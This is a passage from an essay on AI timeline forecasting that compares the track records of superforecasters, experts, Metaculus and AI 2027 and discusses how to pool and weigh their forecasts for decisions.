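Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four came from advances in the same language models, and each alone is only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

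*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes participants' forecasts of how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2030, the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion. Even their first figures now look too low, so the discussion seems to have made these forecasts worse. Metaculus forecasters also underestimated how much computation would be used in training. One part of the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* resolved at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, about 19 times the median of 17,000 shown beside the result.

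Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters apparently expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

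Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute notes that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit these rules.

### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus analysed its record on AI after a critic called its forecasts "near chance". The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions whose answer was a date or quantity.

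For the yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The community's forecasts scored 0.207, and the accuracy-weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

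Whether a score of 0.207 is poor depends on how uncertain the events were. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do no better if every event had a probability of about 71%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming its community was perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The critic's figure of 0.237 came from only some of the questions.

On dates and quantities, the community scored 0.096 on a measure that extends the Brier score to a whole probability curve, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. This is a larger improvement than on yes-or-no questions, but both baselines are easy to beat because neither an automatic 50% nor an even spread uses any knowledge of AI. Extending the current trend, which tournament participants failed to beat, would have been a harder test.

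The forecaster Vasco Grilo measured how far Metaculus forecasts improved on Laplace's rule across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The gain was 1.25 on all questions and 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander describes the AI gain as only about half as big, but 0.88 is about 70% of 1.25. He also points out that the AI questions on Metaculus may simply be harder.

Metaculus warns that a good record on AI questions in general does not guarantee that any particular AI forecast is accurate. Its sample included questions about laws, company strategy and funding, and correctly predicting an export ban is little evidence that someone can predict when general AI will arrive.

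### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. About a third gave an optional range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges did.

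| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
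| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Respondents were good at forecasting the benchmarks, and on average about 81% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Their overall median for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. The median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

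The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey's starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but it grew 4.8 times.

Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy risk and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance happen often, so this one result is weak evidence that the forecast was too low.

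In spring 2026, the LEAP experts forecast how much METR's 80% time horizon would grow by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR's result for Mythos Preview had already covered almost 90% of the growth they expected, measured in doublings. Superforecasters had previously been more sceptical than experts, but on this question they expected faster progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

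For 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks and a 20% chance of completing each of five harder ones. By mid-August, AI had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest IMO problem, and had probably completed a third, making a simple video game. Of the harder tasks, which included organising a wedding, it had arguably completed only one, producing a mathematics paper.

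Planned Obsolescence estimates that AI has progressed 30% to 50% faster than Ajeya Cotra had predicted. Her stated probabilities look more accurate than that, since they imply that AI will complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. AI progressed much faster than she expected in mathematics, but roughly as she expected on tasks that involved organising an event.

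### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors included dated predictions in *AI 2027* so that they could check them later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

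The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the right one for judging the forecast as readers saw it in April 2025.

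The forecast of how much AI speeds up research received an especially low grade. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed some programmers down. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the graders add that the low grade mostly reflects the correction to that estimate, not slow growth since then.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project revised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its calculations. Part of the change may be because it dropped the benchmark predictions from mid-2025 and the computing predictions from late 2025. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The scenario had also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this.

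Kokotajlo and Lifland both had medians later than the scenario, so a pace below 100% does not show that their medians were too early. At 65% of the scenario's pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2028. Lifland's April 2025 median for a slightly harder milestone was 2030. The mid-2028 extrapolation is shaky because most of the scenario's later progress comes from AI speeding up AI research, which could hardly be tested in 2025.

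### Benchmarks, revenue and public reaction

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 consistently underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By 2025 the errors were smaller and went in both directions, at least among people who followed AI closely. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier misses, but AI Digest's respondents were also a different and more enthusiastic group, so their accuracy doesn't show that the earlier groups improved.

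Forecasts of AI's effects were wrong in less uniform ways. AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI and underestimated how fast revenue would grow. One possible reason is that a company can buy AI as soon as it finds a use for it, whereas a national poll about the country's most important problem changes only when people name AI instead of prices or politics. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters also had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

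These results don't clearly show that forecasters are generally too cautious or too excited about AI. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have improved the 2022 benchmark forecasts but made the 2025 forecasts of public concern worse.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

A forecaster can be right about next year's benchmarks and badly wrong about AGI, because an AGI forecast also depends on how much benchmark progress reflects progress towards AGI. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for multi-decade timelines, disagree mainly about this. If they made identical benchmark forecasts, scoring those forecasts would not show whose AGI date was more likely to be right.

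The AI Digest survey offers some support for this argument. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about the same on the benchmark questions (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risk, though risk is a different subject from timelines.

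*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) makes the related objection that a date extrapolated from benchmarks means little unless the target has a testable definition, the measurements are comparable over time, and the forecast allows for changes in the tests themselves. Cotra was also cautious about her own results because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. When AI completed them early, she did not automatically raise her odds of more extreme milestones.

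People expect AGI late for different reasons, and short-range results can rule out some of those reasons. A reader could consider three possibilities and estimate how likely high benchmark scores would be next year under each.

| Possibility | Initial probability | Chance of high scores next year | Probability after high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| AGI later, because benchmark progress slows | 30% | 10% | 7% |
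| AGI later, because benchmark skill does not carry over to real work | 30% | 60% | 40% |

High scores nearly rule out an imminent slowdown in progress and raise the chance of AGI by 2035 by 13 percentage points. They don't change the relative odds of the other two possibilities, which stay at four to three. Distinguishing between those two requires evidence from real work, such as revenue or measured productivity gains.

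The reply is persuasive for forecasts about the next decade but much weaker for forecasts about 2060. In 2022, several superforecasters expected AI progress to run into limits soon, and the benchmark results are evidence against that expectation. The results are weaker evidence against someone who always expected AI systems to score highly but doubted that employers could do much with them.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters gave it, but if he does not, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.

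## How to weigh forecasts from different groups

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave a 31% chance that an AI system would pass an expert-level adversarial Turing test by then. These are different events, so averaging the two numbers would not give the probability of either.

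Anyone who wants to use both forecasts should first convert them to a common definition, then drop or adjust whatever is out of date. The next step is to judge what each group knows, what it has to gain, and how much its opinions rely on the same sources as everyone else's. Pooling the forecasts comes last and often matters less than the earlier steps.

### Translating to one definition

There is no known way to convert a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another, but when one milestone includes another, its probability sets a minimum for the other's. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2060 of "advanced AI", which had to pass four tests, including an adversarial Turing test. A consistent superforecaster would therefore give at least a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test alone by 2060. Samotsvety's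 version of that test, against a person with access to experts, may be somewhat harder. This doesn't give a figure for 2030, but it would probably be higher than the 1% chance superforecasters gave of Nick Bostrom affirming by then that AGI exists, because he might have a stricter standard than the test or take years to decide.

Benjamin Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours is a useful test of this step because it compares five groups but does not consistently account for their different definitions. Todd lists the year by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving.

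| Group | 25% date | Definition in the review | Definition the group used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear | Each leader's own |
| Published researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | All tasks, better than humans | Every task, better and more cheaply |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Four tests, including robotics | As in the review |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus | Four tests, with an Atari game instead of robotics |
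| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Same as Metaculus | Adversarial Turing test only |

Elsewhere in the review, Todd describes the researchers' milestone as AI that does every task better *or* more cheaply than people, but the survey's wording was "better and more cheaply", which is much harder to satisfy.

Adjusting for differences in definition makes the groups disagree more. Of the last three groups, Metaculus users arguably had the hardest definition to meet, yet they gave the earliest date. They also answered about two years after the other two groups, so some of the difference comes from what happened in between.

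### Dropping or adjusting old forecasts

The simplest way to adjust an old forecast, as with Müller and Bostrom's, is to remove the probability it gave to years that have already passed and rescale the rest. Samotsvety's members gave AGI, on average, a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 31% chance by 2030. If nothing built by the end of 2026 counts as AGI, the 31% becomes (31 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 23%.

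That calculation doesn't account for how fast AI improved in the meantime. Metaculus forecasters, who could take this into account, moved their median for general AI from 2040 to 2030 between October 2022 and October 2026. A reader could shift Samotsvety's forecast by the same amount, but the result would partly be a Metaculus forecast.

It is safer to replace an old forecast when a similar group has answered since. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about AGI again in spring 2026, so their 2022 answers are now mainly of historical interest. Samotsvety's forecasts have no such replacement. Reviews also go out of date. Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline forecasts used a Metaculus median of 2039 from 11 October 2022, but by mid-2023 the median was 2031.

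Some evidence supports giving recent forecasts more weight. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* reports that the weights seem to matter much more than the averaging formula, and that weighting by recency and track record works well in at least some cases. However, most questions that have already resolved are short-range, and late forecasters on them often know nearly the whole answer, which nobody forecasting AGI does. A reader who always took the newest AGI forecast would have moved to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones during 2026.

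### What each group knows

Researchers understand how AI systems work, and a survey of thousands of them is less selective than a team of enthusiasts. However, 80,000 Hours argues that someone can publish papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. When eight Epoch AI staff weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how much they trusted each, they gave the 2022 researcher survey the lowest average weight, 8%, although individual weights ranged from 1% to 18%.

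Skilled forecasters have practised stating probabilities and checking how often they were right, which most researchers have not. Their defenders think this habit carries over to unfamiliar subjects. It may, but Samotsvety says that its own record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over periods as long as those in AI timeline forecasts. Practice with elections can teach forecasters not to say 99% too often, but it doesn't teach them how much computation it takes to automate research.

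Forecasting platforms are useful mainly because they update quickly. Metaculus can reflect a new result within a day, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its last survey. But fast updates help only if they follow the evidence, and much of Metaculus's movement in 2025 may have come from new participants.

Specialists have an advantage over the other groups because they show their working. A reader who thinks the AI Futures Project has the wrong doubling time can change it and see how the date moves, which isn't possible with a survey median. But a step in the argument can be too hard for most readers to judge. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander says he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that shortages of computing power won't slow progress in algorithms.

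Company staff see new systems before anyone else, but they also have investors to attract. 80,000 Hours counts company leaders among the people who have been most right about recent progress, despite their excessive optimism, and guesses that AI will arrive later than they say but "maybe only by a few years". Adding a few years to their forecasts is only a rough correction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in February 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Adding three years gives near-certainty by 2033, which is still far more confident than the forecast on Metaculus, where forecasters give a 25% chance that general AI will arrive after October 2036.

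Besides money, concern about how the public will react can affect the date a forecaster publishes. In the comments on *Broad timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, one *AI 2027* co-author recalls giving some weight to warning people that things could change very soon, but was unsure whether this affected the choice of year. Another commenter thought that public forecasts should lean late, because people will dismiss the forecasters if 2027 passes without major change. Both are reasonable views about communication, but acting on either would make a published date a worse guide to what the forecaster believes.

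### Who chooses to forecast

Selection can distort a group's forecast even if every member is honest. For example, 300 of 1,000 people who know enough to forecast AGI might expect it by 2035. If 20% of those 300 take up forecasting, but only 5% of the other 700 do, 60 forecasters will expect AGI by 2035 and 35 won't. Their published forecasts would show a 63% majority for a view that only 30% of qualified people hold. This kind of selection is the usual worry about Metaculus, Samotsvety and the specialists.

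Surveys of published authors may have the opposite bias, because frontier companies publish less than they used to. If the example also included 100 company researchers, 80 of whom expected AGI by 2035, a survey that reached only the original 1,000 people would report 30%, when the figure for all 1,100 is about 35%. The error is small because few people are missing, but if they know more than the rest, the survey loses more information than their numbers suggest.

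We can't assume these two biases cancel out, because nobody knows how large either one is. Selection also doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, since some people began to study AI because they had looked at the evidence and concluded that it would matter soon. Selection makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring their arguments.

### Shared people and shared arguments

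In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors model together because they thought these views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

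The respondents were volunteers, so the results don't show how common deference is elsewhere. They may also understate deference among the people who answered, because people like to think their views are independent. Someone who had read Cotra's report and changed one number could reasonably have claimed an independent view.

Lifland influenced several of the forecasts that a reader might want to combine. Samotsvety thanks him for contributing to its January 2023 forecast, and he now publishes with AI Futures Project. Alexander says he mostly defers to AI Futures Project, and to Lifland's numbers in particular. Treating Samotsvety, AI Futures Project and Alexander as three independent opinions would count some of Lifland's judgement three times.

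A standard formula shows how much overlap costs. If n equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent ones and fifty are worth just under two. The true correlation between AGI forecasts is unknown, because measuring it would require outcomes.

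A rough way to avoid counting shared evidence several times is to average related forecasts with each other before averaging them with the rest. Suppose three forecasters who rely on the same report give 40%, 35% and 30%, and an unrelated one gives 5%. A plain average is 27.5%. Averaging the three first gives 35%, and averaging that with 5% gives 20%. This method can give related forecasts too little weight, since people who share evidence may still have judged it separately, and a good measurement doesn't become less reliable when more people use it.

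### Pooling 1% and 31%

If we treat the superforecasters' and Samotsvety's milestones as if they were the same, the ordinary average of their forecasts, 1% and 31%, is 16%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which Adamczewski considered for the researcher survey. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 1/99, or 0.0101, and 31/69, or 0.449. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.067, or a probability of 6.3%.

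| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (Bostrom affirms AGI) | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Samotsvety (adversarial Turing test) | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16% | 42% | 78% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 40% | 78% |

The two methods give nearly the same results for 2050 and 2100. Their results differ for 2030 because the geometric mean gives more influence to extreme probabilities such as 1%. If the superforecasters had said 5%, the geometric mean would be 13% and the arithmetic mean 18%. An error in translating the definitions could therefore matter almost as much as the choice of formula.

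*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. For example, if two models give probabilities of 1% and 31%, and a reader thinks exactly one is right and each is equally likely to be, the combined probability is 16%. For forecasts that already reflect everything the forecasters know, it recommends the geometric mean of odds, which did better than the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests on past questions. If extreme answers from poor forecasters can't be removed, it suggests a method that resists outliers, such as the median.

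*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the table above, pooling each outcome separately gives a 6% chance of AGI before 2030, 26% between 2030 and 2050, and 60% later or never. These outcomes cover every possibility, but their probabilities add up to 92%. Scaling them up to 100%, as one commenter proposes, would raise the chance of AGI before 2030 to 7% just because the question about later years had two parts. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem.

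The same post argues that a single unreliable source can dominate a geometric mean. If the superforecasters had given exactly zero for 2030, the mean would have been zero regardless of Samotsvety's forecast. A commenter on *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told* points out that a few participants in the 2022 tournament did put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

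Defenders of the geometric mean reply that an extreme probability often reflects better information. One of them simulated experts who watch the same evidence accumulate but stop at different, unknown times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean because it gave their forecasts more weight. That reasoning doesn't apply to these two forecasts, since the more extreme one is older.

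Both averages are wrong when forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, each finds separate evidence against an event, and each ends at 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, which gives a probability of 10%. Some forecasters approximate this by moving a pooled probability towards 0% or 100%. That would be hard to justify for AI timelines, because the forecasters share so much of their evidence.

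The arithmetic mean is the better choice for the 2030 figures. The two groups disagreed about whether the systems of 2022 were anywhere near AGI, which is close to a choice between two models, and probably no one can distinguish a 1% chance of AGI from a 3% chance. But each group's forecast took into account everything the group had considered, which is an argument for the geometric mean, so the fairest summary of the two forecasts is a range from 6% to 16%.

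### Epoch AI's weights

In its 2023 review, Epoch AI took the arithmetic mean of five models, reasoning that each started from different assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for five judgement-based forecasts. It weighted each model and forecast by the average of the weights its eight staff members chose.

| Models | Weight | Judgement-based forecasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | Samotsvety | 40% |
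| Semi-informative priors | 28% | Metaculus | 23% |
| Past shifts in economic growth | 16% | Cotra | 17% |
| Rate of important discoveries in AI | 3% | Karnofsky | 12% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% |
| **Pooled median** | **2089** | **Pooled median** | **2045** |

The 44-year gap probably comes more from the evidence each group used than from the choice of formula. Three of the five models extrapolate from long historical records and have medians after 2100, while all five judgement-based medians are 2060 or earlier. Epoch AI suggests that people making judgements were mostly thinking about recent machine learning and trends in research inputs.

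The models' combined forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. One staff member gave the biological anchors model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. The models' listed probabilities combine to a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 under the first set of weights and 16% under the second. Weighting matters little for the judgement-based forecasts because their probabilities for 2050 all lie between 40% and 63%.

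Cotra derived her personal forecast from her model, and Karnofsky also drew on several of the models. Epoch AI pooled models and judgements separately, so neither pooled median includes both Cotra's model and her personal forecast. Averaging the two medians, 2089 and 2045, would count her model twice. Epoch AI asked readers not to take the weights too literally and said they did not necessarily reflect what its staff believed about timelines.

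### Deferring or building a model

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave most readers with a very wide distribution. A reader with a narrow one would have to think it very unlikely that equally capable people see the matter more clearly than she does. He thinks mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

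Todd draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same disagreement. Since none of the groups seems especially reliable, he gives each some weight but prefers to reason from what drives AI progress. This lets him tell which new evidence should change his mind, whereas someone who only averages other people's forecasts has to wait for those forecasts to change.

Deference can also distort the opinions that people defer to. Suppose one analyst gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, another gives it 40%, and twenty readers adopt the second analyst's figure. A survey of all 22 people would find an average of 39%, although only the two analysts have thought about the question and their average is 25%. A commenter on *Broad timelines* tries to avoid such "deference cascades" by publishing probabilities close to their own independent view. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends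 the simpler precaution of saying whose forecast one has borrowed, or that one has no independent view.

A person whose forecast others will pool should publish what she concludes from her own reasoning, because a forecast that already averages other people's views adds no new information to the pool. When she has to act, she should usually widen that forecast to allow for people who disagree. Most readers lack the time and background to build a model that deserves much weight, so they would do better to pool a few independent forecasts.

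### The date that matters to a decision

Decisions usually depend on the probability of AGI by a particular date rather than on the median forecast. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2030. It's worth buying if the chance of AGI by then exceeds 10%, whether the median is 2041 or 2060. The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts (16%) exceeds that threshold but the geometric mean (6%) doesn't, so the decision depends on which average is used. If the damage were $50 billion, the threshold would be 2% and the precaution would be worth buying under either average.

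If a precaution is worth having once the chance of AGI reaches 10%, the deadline for it is the date by which forecasters give AGI a 10% chance of arriving. Among Samotsvety's members, the average 10% date was 2026 and the average median was 2041, so a government that prepared for the median would have been 15 years late by its own standard. A more expensive precaution might be worth having only at 25%, which would make the 25% date the deadline. Ord compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date he likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

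Some decisions depend on when people adopt AI rather than when it becomes capable. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it would be doing half of them within another ten years. Someone planning a retraining programme needs both estimates.

Late dates matter too, because they affect whether slow projects are worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more. The commenter who worried about deference cascades disagrees about people working on AI risk, and thinks most of them should still concentrate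 on early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it's easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's.
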